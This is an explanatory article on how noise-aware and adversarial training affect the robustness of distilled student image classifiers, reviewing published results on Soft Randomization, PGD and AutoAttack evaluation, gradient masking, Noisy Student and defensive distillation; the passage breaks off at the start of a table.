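# How adversarial and noise-aware retraining affects the robustness of student models to input noise

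## What are a student model, input noise and robustness?

A student model is a neural network trained to imitate another network, its teacher, through a procedure called knowledge distillation. The teacher is usually large and accurate, and the student is small enough to run on a phone or a cheap server. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) used image classifiers of typical sizes. The largest teacher had about 46.2 million parameters, while the student had about 2.3 million and needed roughly 1.4% of the teacher's arithmetic to classify a picture.

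This shrinking preserves clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on undisturbed test inputs, fairly well, but it does not ensure resistance to disturbed inputs. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled an ordinary teacher into that small student on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the student classified 93.53% of the test images correctly. After an attack slightly changed each image, its accuracy was 0.0%. Camera grain, fog, street noise and typing errors can also disturb inputs without an attacker. An obvious remedy is to include disturbed inputs in the student's training. Whether that works, and how it affects clean accuracy and computing time, depends a good deal on what "disturbed" means and how the result is measured.

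### Distillation and its loss

A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/t)

The temperature t is normally 1, and a higher t flattens the probabilities. Ordinary training compares them with a hard label, which puts probability 1 on the true class and 0 everywhere else. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that a trained network's small probabilities also hold information. A picture of a BMW has little chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far better chance of that than of passing for a carrot. Distillation therefore uses the teacher's whole set of probabilities, the soft labels, as training targets. The usual loss mixes both kinds of target:

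loss = (1 − a) · cross-entropy(student, true label) + a · t² · KL(student, teacher)

Cross-entropy here is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the true class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they agree. The weight a sets the balance between the two. In *Noise as a Resource for Learning in Knowledge Distillation*, Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2019) used a = 0.9 and t = 4, which they describe as common choices.

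Suppose the picture shows a cat, and the classes are cat, dog and truck. The logits in this example are invented.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Teacher's probabilities, t = 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.0003 |
| Teacher's probabilities, t = 4 | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 |
| Student's logits | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's probabilities, t = 1 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
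| Student's probabilities, t = 4 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

By the hard label the student has almost nothing left to learn: its cross-entropy is −ln 0.965, or 0.036. But it rates dog and truck as equally likely, and the teacher does not. At t = 4 the divergence is 0.1095, so the loss is 0.1 × 0.036 + 0.9 × 16 × 0.1095 ≈ 1.58, nearly all of it from the teacher's term. The resulting gradient raises the student's score for dog and lowers its score for truck. The factor t² is there because the gradients of the soft term shrink roughly as 1/t²; without it, every change of temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. (Hinton and colleagues wrote the soft term as a cross-entropy weighted by the teacher's probabilities, which amounts to a KL divergence with the arguments swapped. Here that gives 0.093. Both versions vanish when student and teacher agree.)

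In Hinton and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors, and a small one trained on hard labels without regularization made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at temperature 20. Only the large network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, but they credited part of the student's gain to what the teacher had learned from those shifts. So a student can benefit from a teacher's training on perturbed inputs without training on any itself, at least when the perturbation is this mild.

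### Noise, corruptions and attacks

Random noise, such as Gaussian noise on pixels, background chatter in a recording or typos in a sentence, does not depend on the model. Common corruptions are a wider family of ordinary image damage that includes random noise, blur, snow, low contrast and JPEG compression. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a particular model err. The change is usually computed from that model's own weights and stays within a stated limit, epsilon. For images, epsilon is often 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Wrong labels in the training data and noise in a network's weights are separate problems, not covered here.

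*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy on test images under randomly drawn corruptions. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines both in terms of the error set, which contains every input the model misclassifies. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted input falls outside this set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean input lies more than a distance epsilon from it. A single misclassified point within epsilon of an image means the model isn't adversarially robust on that image, but it may barely change the model's average accuracy under random corruption.

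A small adversarial perturbation can do far more damage than larger random noise. For example, a CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so 3,072 values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each value has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, about 5.5. An adversarial perturbation of at most 8/255 per value has a length of at most 0.031 × √3072, about 1.7.

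To see why, take a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat plane. All that counts is how far a perturbation carries the image towards the plane. Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1 along any single direction, however many dimensions there are, and the rest of its length goes sideways. If the classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies, the plane must lie 2.33 standard deviations away, which is a distance of 0.23. So this model is right on 99% of noisy images at distance 5.5, and it has an error at distance 0.23 for anyone who knows where to look. An attacker with the 8/255 limit gives each of the 3,072 changes the sign that moves the image towards the plane. If the classifier's weights are all of similar size, the changes add up to a push of nearly the full 1.7. (If a few weights dominate, the push is smaller.)

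Ford and colleagues measured real image classifiers' error rates under noise and the distance from each image to the nearest error they could find. Although neural networks are not linear, most test images fell close to the relationship predicted for a linear model. For one CIFAR-10 image, the classifier mislabeled 0.21% of noisy copies as "frog" at a typical distance of 2.22 from the original, and a gradient-based search found an error at distance 0.159.

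### How researchers score corruption robustness

ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the large ImageNet photo collection, applies 15 corruptions at five severities each. Its score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption one adds up the model's error rates over the five severities, divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick, and then averages over the 15 corruptions:

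mCE = average over c of (Σₛ error of model on c at severity s) / (Σₛ error of AlexNet on c at severity s)

A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet scores 100 when the ratio is expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. Its error on clean images was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, so its advantage was smaller on corrupted images than on clean ones. The relative mCE accounts for this by subtracting each network's clean error before dividing. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness measured this way had, if anything, declined from AlexNet to ResNet. A student's mCE can likewise improve just because the student has become more accurate in general.

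CIFAR-10-C does the same for the small CIFAR-10 images. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) counts 19 corruptions in it. Papers on student models often report plain average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, as Arani and colleagues do, for which higher is better.

Training on noise and the choice of file format can both distort such scores. Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's corruptions, so a student trained on it has already trained on part of the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions and want researchers to declare it when they do. Ford and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of their overall score, presumably for the same reason. The file format can have a surprisingly large effect. One of Ford and colleagues' ImageNet models, trained with Gaussian noise, was 57% accurate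 under the strongest Gaussian corruption when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published JPEG files of the same corruption.

### Three training objectives

Write S for the student, x for an input, y for its label, δ for a perturbation and L for the loss. Training then looks for the weights that minimize one of these quantities, averaged over the training data:

| Training | Quantity to minimize | Source of δ |
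|---|---|---|
| Standard | L(S(x), y) | none |
| Noise-aware | average over δ of L(S(x + δ), y) | a random draw, e.g. Gaussian with standard deviation σ |
| Adversarial | maximum over δ of L(S(x + δ), y) | the worst perturbation within epsilon |

The noise-aware and adversarial rows repeat the split between average and worst case. Noise-aware training estimates the average with one random draw per image at each training step, which adds almost no computation. Adversarial training has to search for the maximum, and it repeats the search each time an image comes up because the student's weights have changed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the min-max form and the procedure that most later work follows, which is to attack the current network and then take an ordinary training step on the attacked images. The resulting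 networks withstand attack much better but are somewhat less accurate on clean images. On a single graphics card, Goldblum and colleagues needed about 41 hours to train their small network this way with a ten-step attack, against about 5 hours for clean distillation, in which the student receives only unperturbed inputs.

In distillation, the teacher's soft labels replace or supplement y. The student receives x + δ and the teacher receives the clean x, so the student is trained to give the same answer on the perturbed input as the teacher gives on the clean one. Arani and colleagues did this with Gaussian noise, and Goldblum and colleagues did it with adversarial examples, which is called adversarial distillation. Their losses also differ slightly, because the true-label term uses the noisy input in Arani's and the clean input in Goldblum's. In most of Goldblum's CIFAR-10 runs, a = 1, which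 removes this term.

### PGD, AutoAttack and gradient masking

The standard search for the worst perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It goes as follows.

1. Start from the clean image plus a small random perturbation within epsilon.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
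3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than epsilon from the original, or outside the valid range.
5. Go back to step 2 until the set number of steps is used up.

If a pixel has a value of 100, an epsilon of 8 lets PGD raise it to at most 108. With a random start of 97, a step size of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, the value rises to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, then stops at 108. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with 7 such steps. It was 87.3% accurate on clean images, 56.1% under an attack that takes a single large step, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20).

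The network is the same throughout, and only the attack has improved. Robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains under a stated attack. It is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack could lower it and no attack can rule that out.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives two reasons why PGD can overstate robustness, its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss shrinks toward zero as the model's probability for the true class approaches 1, until floating-point rounding makes it exactly zero. Multiplying all logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the model's decisions.

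AutoAttack tests robustness by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved forms of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and then resume from the best point so far. One keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

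AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of Mądry's network fell comparatively little, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack has since become the usual reference test. By the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to rank more than 120 defence models.

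The worst failures in Croce and Hein's results are cases of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker. PGD follows the gradient, so if the gradient is zero or points the wrong way, the attack fails to find adversarial examples that lie close by. One model in their set, by Pang and colleagues, had 89.48% accuracy under the improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% under the full AutoAttack.

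This problem was widespread. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking. In defensive distillation, the teacher and student share one architecture. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the technique's apparent robustness also came from masking, and later attacks broke it.

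Athalye and colleagues list warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step one
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access
- random sampling finds errors that the gradient search missed
- a larger epsilon does not help the attacker
- some accuracy is left even when the perturbation has no limit

However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this checklist misses some cases of masking, so passing it is not conclusive. A student's robustness figure from PGD-20 alone therefore deserves less trust than one from AutoAttack, especially when the training method adds randomness to the network or produces very confident outputs.

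### Two meanings of "retraining"

"Retraining" can mean training a student on perturbed inputs from the start or fine-tuning a finished student on them. Most experiments on robust students do the former. Goldblum and colleagues, for example, initialize the student's weights and then train it on attacked inputs for all 200 passes through the data. Athalye and colleagues use "adversarial retraining" to mean adversarial training.

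Someone with a student already in use would probably prefer to fine-tune it, since that should take less training than starting over, but results from training from scratch do not show that fine-tuning works equally well. A network that has learned to rely on features that noise destroys may still rely on them after a short second round of training. The older studies that Hendrycks and Dietterich review, which tested ordinary image classifiers rather than students, are not very encouraging. Fine-tuning on one type of blur did not improve performance on other blurs, and fine-tuning on several at once could slightly lower performance. Fine-tuning on noisy images could also leave a network underfitted, and the researchers who found this addressed it by training the network to give the same probabilities for a noisy image as for its clean original.

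## What does training a student on random noise gain and cost?

Distillation on clean images barely improves a student's accuracy on corrupted images. Arani and colleagues trained a small classifier with 0.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10, with and without a teacher of 2.2 million parameters, five times each. The teacher raised clean accuracy from 93.95% to 94.28% and mean corruption accuracy (mCA) from 74.38% to 74.57%. The mCA gain was smaller than either standard deviation across runs (0.67 and 0.29). Five other distillation methods, in which the student also imitates the teacher's internal activity or the relations it finds between images, reached an mCA of 74.70% to 75.33%.

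The mCA is accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, computed only over the images that the student classifies correctly when they are clean. This restriction matters once noise in training starts to lower clean accuracy.

### Noise as a penalty on the gradient

Noise in the training inputs changes what the student learns in a way that a short calculation makes visible. Take one output f of the student, a fixed target T, and Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ on every input value. Write g for the gradient of f with respect to the input and H for the matrix of its second derivatives. For small noise,

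f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Put this into the squared error and keep the terms up to second order in δ:

(T − f(x + δ))² ≈ (T − f(x))² − 2(T − f(x))(g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ) + (g·δ)²

Now average over the noise. The term g·δ averages to zero because the noise is as often positive as negative. Its square averages to σ²|g|², and δᵀHδ averages to σ² times the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. This leaves

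average loss ≈ (T − f(x))² + σ²|g|² − σ²(T − f(x)) · trace(H)

The first term is the loss on clean inputs. The second penalizes steep gradients and grows with the square of the noise level. The third is inconvenient because it can be negative, but it fades as the student fits its targets and T − f(x) approaches zero. *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that, for training, the whole noise term reduces to a penalty on first derivatives alone.

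Suppose the target is 1 and two students both output 0.9 on a clean image, but their gradients there have lengths 1 and 3. Both have a squared error of 0.01, so clean training favours neither. Noise with σ = 0.1 adds a penalty of about σ²|g|², which is 0.01 for the first student and 0.09 for the second. Their losses become 0.02 and 0.10, so training now favours the flatter student. Under noise, that student's output has a standard deviation of about σ|g| = 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the other. An attacker can also change its output less, because a perturbation of length r shifts the output by at most about r|g|. But a classifier has to change its output over the short distance between a cat and a similar-looking dog, and the penalty discourages steep changes, so clean accuracy will probably suffer.

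Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, tested the penalty directly by training nine-layer networks without a teacher or noise and adding the squared gradient to the loss with varying weight. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With no penalty, a network was 64.78% accurate on clean images and 17.69% accurate under the strongest Gaussian noise tested. With the largest penalty, it was 61.37% and 44.96% accurate, a loss of 3.4 points on clean images and a gain of 27 points under the strongest noise. A very light penalty improved both (65.62% and 23.99%). Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under the strongest noise to 13.76% and 15.77% respectively, so the benefit does not come from regularization in general.

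When a student learns from a teacher, the effect of noise depends heavily on which of them receives it. If only the student does, the target stays fixed and the calculation above applies. If both do, Srinivas and Fleuret show that the penalty becomes σ²|∇T − ∇S|², the squared gap between the teacher's gradient and the student's, so the student learns to be as steep as the teacher. Matching gradients can help for a different reason, because it gives the student information about how the teacher behaves around each training image. When they trained a four-layer student to match the teacher's gradients as well as its outputs, clean accuracy rose from 26.97% to 33.39% with five training images per class, but fell from 56.65% to 54.57% with the full 500.

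Gaussian noise may also be an inefficient way to match gradients. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) observes that most random directions lead away from anything resembling a real image, and conjectures that perturbations computed from the teacher's gradient would need far fewer samples.

The calculation holds only for small noise. At σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR image, the noise has a typical length of 5.5, and a real network's gradient can change many times over that distance. Classifiers are also rarely trained on squared error. For cross-entropy, Srinivas and Fleuret derive a similar penalty, in which the squared gradient is divided by the squared probability of the true class, but they found it less stable in practice. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effects, but their sizes have to be measured.

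### Soft Randomization and its price in clean accuracy

Arani and colleagues call their method Soft Randomization. It is distillation with noise on the student's side only: the student receives x + δ, while a teacher that has trained on clean images alone labels the clean x. With a = 0.9 and t = 4, as in their ordinary distillation, the loss is

loss = (1 − a) · cross-entropy(S(x + δ), y) + a · t² · KL(S(x + δ), T(x))

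The KL term compares the probabilities at temperature t. The idea is that an accurate teacher can steer the student back toward features that matter for recognizing the object, which reduces the usual loss of clean accuracy. The student trains this way from the start, for 200 passes through the data. Unlike randomized smoothing, which adds noise at test time to obtain a guarantee, this method adds noise only during training.

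The natural baseline for Soft Randomization is plain Gaussian augmentation, which trains the same small network on x + δ with the true labels and no teacher. Arani and colleagues ran both on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The "lead" columns give Soft Randomization's accuracy minus that of plain augmentation. The top row has no noise, so it compares ordinary distillation with ordinary training.

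| σ | Augmentation, CIFAR-10 | Soft Randomization, CIFAR-10 | Lead, CIFAR-10 | Lead, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.95 | 94.28 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 89.09 | 89.88 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 83.41 | 84.07 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 78.00 | 78.51 | 0.51 | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | 72.88 | 73.35 | 0.47 | −0.43 |
| 0.5 | 68.39 | 68.95 | 0.56 | −0.79 |

The Soft Randomization student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 4.40, 5.81, 5.56, 5.16 and 4.40 points with successive increases of 0.1 in σ. This is about half a point for every 0.01 of σ, or for every 2.5 brightness levels on the 0-to-255 scale. The smallest amount of noise, σ = 0.01, does not reduce accuracy, and the student still scores 94.29%. At σ = 0.05, it scores 92.57%.

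The teacher hardly changes this loss of accuracy. Between no noise and σ = 0.5, the student with a teacher loses 25.33 points and the student without one loses 25.56. Soft Randomization is ahead at every noise level on CIFAR-10, but 0.33 points of its lead were already there without noise, and the teacher adds at most about half a point beyond that. The same pattern appears on CINIC, a test set of ImageNet pictures in CIFAR-10's ten classes, where the distilled student falls from 69.13% without noise to 65.44% at σ = 0.1, against 64.89% for plain augmentation.

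Noise lowers accuracy less on SVHN, perhaps because digits are simple shapes. At σ = 0.1, the Soft Randomization student loses only 0.79 points, falling from 96.80% to 96.01%. Its lead over plain augmentation shrinks steadily as noise increases and is gone by σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.5, plain augmentation scores 80.48% and Soft Randomization 79.69%, but the runs vary too much (standard deviations of 0.53 and 0.83) to read much into the reversal. The lead may shrink because the teacher's soft labels describe details of the clean image that heavy noise erases from the student's input, so the student would be learning to reproduce distinctions it cannot detect. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

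### Which corruptions improve and which get worse

Training the student on noise improves its accuracy on corrupted images far more than clean distillation did. The next table gives the Soft Randomization student's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, again counting only images whose clean versions it classifies correctly.

| σ | mCA | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | JPEG | Frost | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
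| 0 | 74.6 | 42.8 | 48.8 | 79.9 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.0 |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 93.3 | 91.3 | 75.8 | 59.1 |
| 0.1 | 86.5 | 96.7 | 83.6 | 95.5 | 90.7 | 66.1 | 51.5 |
| 0.2 | 86.6 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 96.9 | 84.5 | 55.9 | 43.3 |
| 0.5 | 85.1 | 98.3 | 89.3 | 98.1 | 68.1 | 47.5 | 37.3 |

Accuracy more than doubles under Gaussian noise, which the student trained on. It also improves under glass blur and JPEG compression, which the student was not trained on. Accuracy under fog and low contrast gets much worse. The gradient penalty may explain this, since both corruptions shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, and a student that has learned to respond weakly to small differences may not detect the ones that remain. Accuracy under frost improves up to a point and then declines. The later comparison of noise types addresses whether adversarial training produces the same trade-off.

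The mCA overstates the benefit of heavy training noise for two reasons. First, four of the 19 corruptions (Gaussian, impulse, shot and speckle noise) closely resemble the training noise. Between σ = 0 and σ = 0.1, the average over these four rises from 54.2% to 94.6%, while the average over the other 15 rises only from 80.0% to 84.4%. Second, the mCA excludes images that the student misclassifies when clean, and students trained with more noise misclassify more clean images. Multiplying the mCA by clean accuracy corrects for this exclusion, giving the share of all test images that the student classifies correctly both clean and corrupted. At σ = 0.1, this share is 0.865 × 89.88%, or 77.7%.

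| σ | Correct clean and corrupted, all 19 corruptions | The same, without the four noise types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.3 | 75.4 |
| 0.02 | 73.6 | 77.1 |
| 0.05 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| 0.1 | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 70.2 |
| 0.5 | 58.7 | 56.3 |

(These shares leave out images that the student gets wrong when clean and right when corrupted, so ordinary accuracy on corrupted images would be somewhat higher.)

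The mCA peaks at σ = 0.2, but by this count the best noise level is between 0.05 and 0.1, and by σ = 0.5 the student does much worse than one trained without noise. For blur, weather and digital damage alone, the gain peaks at about two points at σ = 0.05 and almost disappears at σ = 0.1. Training with more noise therefore makes more sense for grainy images than for foggy ones, but there is little reason to go beyond σ = 0.1 for either on images like these.

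Arani and colleagues report results for each corruption for Soft Randomization but not for plain augmentation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the teacher. The two methods have similar clean accuracy, so augmentation alone may well account for most of the improvement.

### The claim of adversarial robustness

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.05, the paper's Soft Randomization student was 15.56% accurate under PGD-20 attack, compared with 0.38% for the student trained with only plain augmentation. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Generalization and Robustness with Noisy Collaboration in Knowledge Distillation* (Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz, 2019), gave 16.75% and 0.41%. The figures seem to differ because the earlier version includes only images that the student classifies correctly when clean. Dividing 15.56% by the clean accuracy of 0.9257 gives 16.8%, close to the earlier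 figure.

The attack used an epsilon of 0.031 (8/255), started from five random points and kept the worst result. Its step size was 0.03, nearly as large as epsilon, so each step moved a pixel value across about half its permitted range and the attack could not make fine adjustments. A step of 2/255, about 0.008, is more common. Croce and Hein's criticism of PGD's fixed step size applies fairly strongly here, and Arani and colleagues' own longer attacks support it. All figures in this table are accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent.

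| σ | Augmentation, 20 steps | Augmentation, 1,000 steps | Soft Randomization, 20 steps | Soft Randomization, 100 steps | Soft Randomization, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.83 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 15.56 | 3.80 | 1.91 |
| 0.2 | 12.19 | 9.68 | 24.14 | 16.87 | 15.98 |
| 0.5 | 22.34 | 20.79 | 23.54 | 21.85 | 21.79 |

At σ = 0.05, almost nine tenths of the apparent robustness disappears when the attack runs longer. Arani and colleagues write that the method keeps its level of robustness after 100 steps. This is roughly true at σ = 0.2, but at σ = 0.05 accuracy halves again between 100 and 1,000 steps. Their argument that low noise gives considerable robustness with little loss of clean accuracy relies on the 20-step figures and doesn't hold under longer attacks.

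On this evidence, a real difference remains at σ = 0.2, where the Soft Randomization student has 15.98% accuracy under attack and the student trained with plain augmentation has 9.68%. The difference is larger on SVHN, at 51.39% against 25.94% after 20 attack steps and 34.48% against 17.40% after 1,000. The teacher's soft labels therefore seem to help the student against attacks at moderate noise levels. At σ = 0.5 the teacher makes little difference on either dataset.

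Arani and colleagues also checked for gradient masking by raising epsilon. Accuracy fell to zero, as it should, but this rules out only one of several warning signs. On SVHN at σ = 0.5, the Soft Randomization student was 35.74% accurate after 15 attack steps and 40.13% after 20. More steps should make an attack stronger, so this result suggests that the attack was poorly tuned. AutoAttack might well lower all these figures further.

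Even if the student's 16% accuracy under the longest attack is taken at face value, training on random noise is a poor trade, because clean accuracy falls ten points to 84.07%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under PGD-20, though the comparison is rough because the network was different and the attack was shorter. Training on random noise helps a little by flattening the gradient near each training image, but it is an indirect defence because the noise hardly moves an image in the direction an attacker would choose. Someone who needs robustness to attacks would do better to include attacked images in the distillation, as Goldblum and colleagues did.

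### When does a clean teacher help a student that sees noise?

Arani and colleagues' clean-accuracy results leave it unclear when a teacher is worth having. Hong, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Student-Teacher Learning from Clean Inputs to Noisy Inputs*, studied this with a student whose test images are noisy too. Their student imitates the teacher's features, meaning the activations of its inner layers, instead of its output probabilities:

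loss = error(S(x + δ), y) + λ · |features of S(x + δ) − features of T(x)|²

Hong and colleagues use the same architecture for teacher and student and explicitly do not study model compression. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about how small students would behave.

The teacher's help can vanish if training goes on too long. A proof for two-layer linear networks shows that, under certain conditions, a student trained until its loss is zero ends up with almost the same weights with or without the feature term. When there are fewer training images than input dimensions, many different weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from a small starting point settles on nearly the same ones either way, so the teacher affects the weights during training more than the final weights. In experiments with nonlinear networks of 20,000 hidden units trained on synthetic data,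 test error was always lowest before the end of training, and the teacher gave a significant benefit only when training stopped early.

The amount of training data for both the teacher and the student also matters. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, Hong and colleagues gave the student 320 noisy images per class and looked for the smallest teacher training set that would reduce the student's test error by at least 4% in relative terms.

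| Noise σ in the student's images | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images per class the teacher needs | 200 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 800 |

A student with a harder task needs a better teacher. But even a very good teacher helps little if the student has too few images to learn from, or enough to learn the relevant features on its own. Between these extremes, the more images the student has, the better the teacher must be. The teacher's advantage in Soft Randomization may be so small because CIFAR-10's full training set has 5,000 images per class. Srinivas and Fleuret's gradient matching followed the same pattern, with large gains at five images per class and a loss at 500.

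A teacher's accuracy also doesn't fully determine how well its student learns. Hong and colleagues built teachers that compute the same function but expose their features in groups, so that the student receives only the sum over each group of neurons. Unless the student had very few samples, larger groups led to higher test error. For a linear version of this setup with a perfect teacher, they prove that the number of samples the student needs depends on the size of the groups and (weakly) on the number of inputs, but not on how many inputs are relevant to the answer. A student that receives only the final target needs at least as many samples, in order of magnitude, as there are relevant inputs. By this reasoning, a teacher that passes on only its output probabilities, as in Soft Randomization, is harder to learn from than one that also exposes its features.

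### Noisy Student

The best-known use of noise in student training aimed instead for higher accuracy. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) used students at least as large as their teachers. They trained a teacher on ImageNet's labeled photographs and had it label another 300 million images, from which they selected a balanced set of 130 million (81 million distinct). They then trained a student on both sets with noise applied. The student became the next teacher, and the cycle ran three times.

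"Noise" here means RandAugment, dropout and stochastic depth. RandAugment changes the image, for example by shifting its brightness, contrast or sharpness. Dropout switches off random units of the network, and stochastic depth skips random layers. Only RandAugment is input noise, and none of the three is Gaussian pixel noise.

The final network reached 88.4% on ImageNet, a record at the time and 3.4 points above the best earlier network of its family. Xie and colleagues attribute 0.5 points of this gain to the larger model and 2.9 to the whole procedure, which combines noise with extra data and repeated training. A smaller experiment separates the effects of noise and data. It used the same mid-sized architecture for teacher and student and did not repeat the training. The baseline without extra images scored 84.0%, and a student trained with 130 million extra images, but no noise on them,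 scored 84.3%. Adding dropout and stochastic depth raised this to 84.6%, and adding input noise (RandAugment) raised it to 85.1%. The extra data therefore contributed 0.3 points and the noise 0.8, of which 0.5 came from input noise. The labeled images had noise in every run, so the 0.8 points reflect only the effect of noise on the extra images. With only 1.3 million extra images, the data alone did not help (83.2% against a baseline of 83.3%), but adding noise raised the student's score to 83.9%.

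When the teacher produced its labels under noise, the student's accuracy dropped from 85.1% to 84.4%. This is consistent with the design of Soft Randomization, where the teacher always sees the clean image.

Robustness to corrupted images improved a great deal, although Xie and colleagues had not aimed for it. On ImageNet-C, the largest network's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 42.5 to 28.3 with the same architecture and image size, so model size cannot explain the change. However, clean accuracy also rose, from 85.5% to 88.4%, which lowers mCE by itself, and RandAugment's brightness and contrast operations overlap with the benchmark's corruptions. Xie and colleagues compared training with and without noise only on clean accuracy, so we cannot tell how much of the gain on corrupted images came from noise and how much from the 130 million extra images. Under a ten-step PGD attack with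 an epsilon of 16, accuracy rose only from 1.1% to 4.4%.

Noise raised clean accuracy in the Noisy Student experiments but mostly lowered it in those of Arani and colleagues. One likely reason is the kind of noise, because a photograph still looks normal after being brightened or shifted, but not after being heavily speckled. Capacity may be another reason, since the largest Noisy Student network has 480 million parameters, nearly 700 times as many as Arani and colleagues' student. That network took six days to train on 2,048 processor cores.

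## Does a student need adversarial training, or does it inherit robustness?

Adversarial training took about eight times as long as clean distillation in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, so training would take much less computation if a student could become robust just by imitating its teacher on clean images. Defensive distillation, an early attempt at this, appeared to work even without a robust teacher.

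### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used distillation purely as a defence and did not try to shrink the network in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*.

1. Train a first network on hard labels, dividing its logits by a high temperature t before the softmax.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
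3. Train a second network of the same architecture on these soft labels, again at temperature t.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

Neither network trains on a perturbed image. The expected protection comes from the temperature, through the derivative of a class probability qᵢ with respect to a pixel x:

∂qᵢ/∂x = (1/t) · qᵢ · (∂zᵢ/∂x − Σₗ qₗ · ∂zₗ/∂x)

If the logits z stay the same, a higher temperature t makes every derivative smaller, so a small change to a pixel changes the output less. Papernot and colleagues expected the second network's weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, though they wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

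They tested the idea with an attack that finds the most influential pixels and sets them, a few at a time, to an extreme value. The attack can change at most 112 input values and succeeds if the network outputs a class the attacker chose in advance. For each of 100 test images, they tried to make the network output each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent, so lower is better for the defence.

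| Training temperature | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
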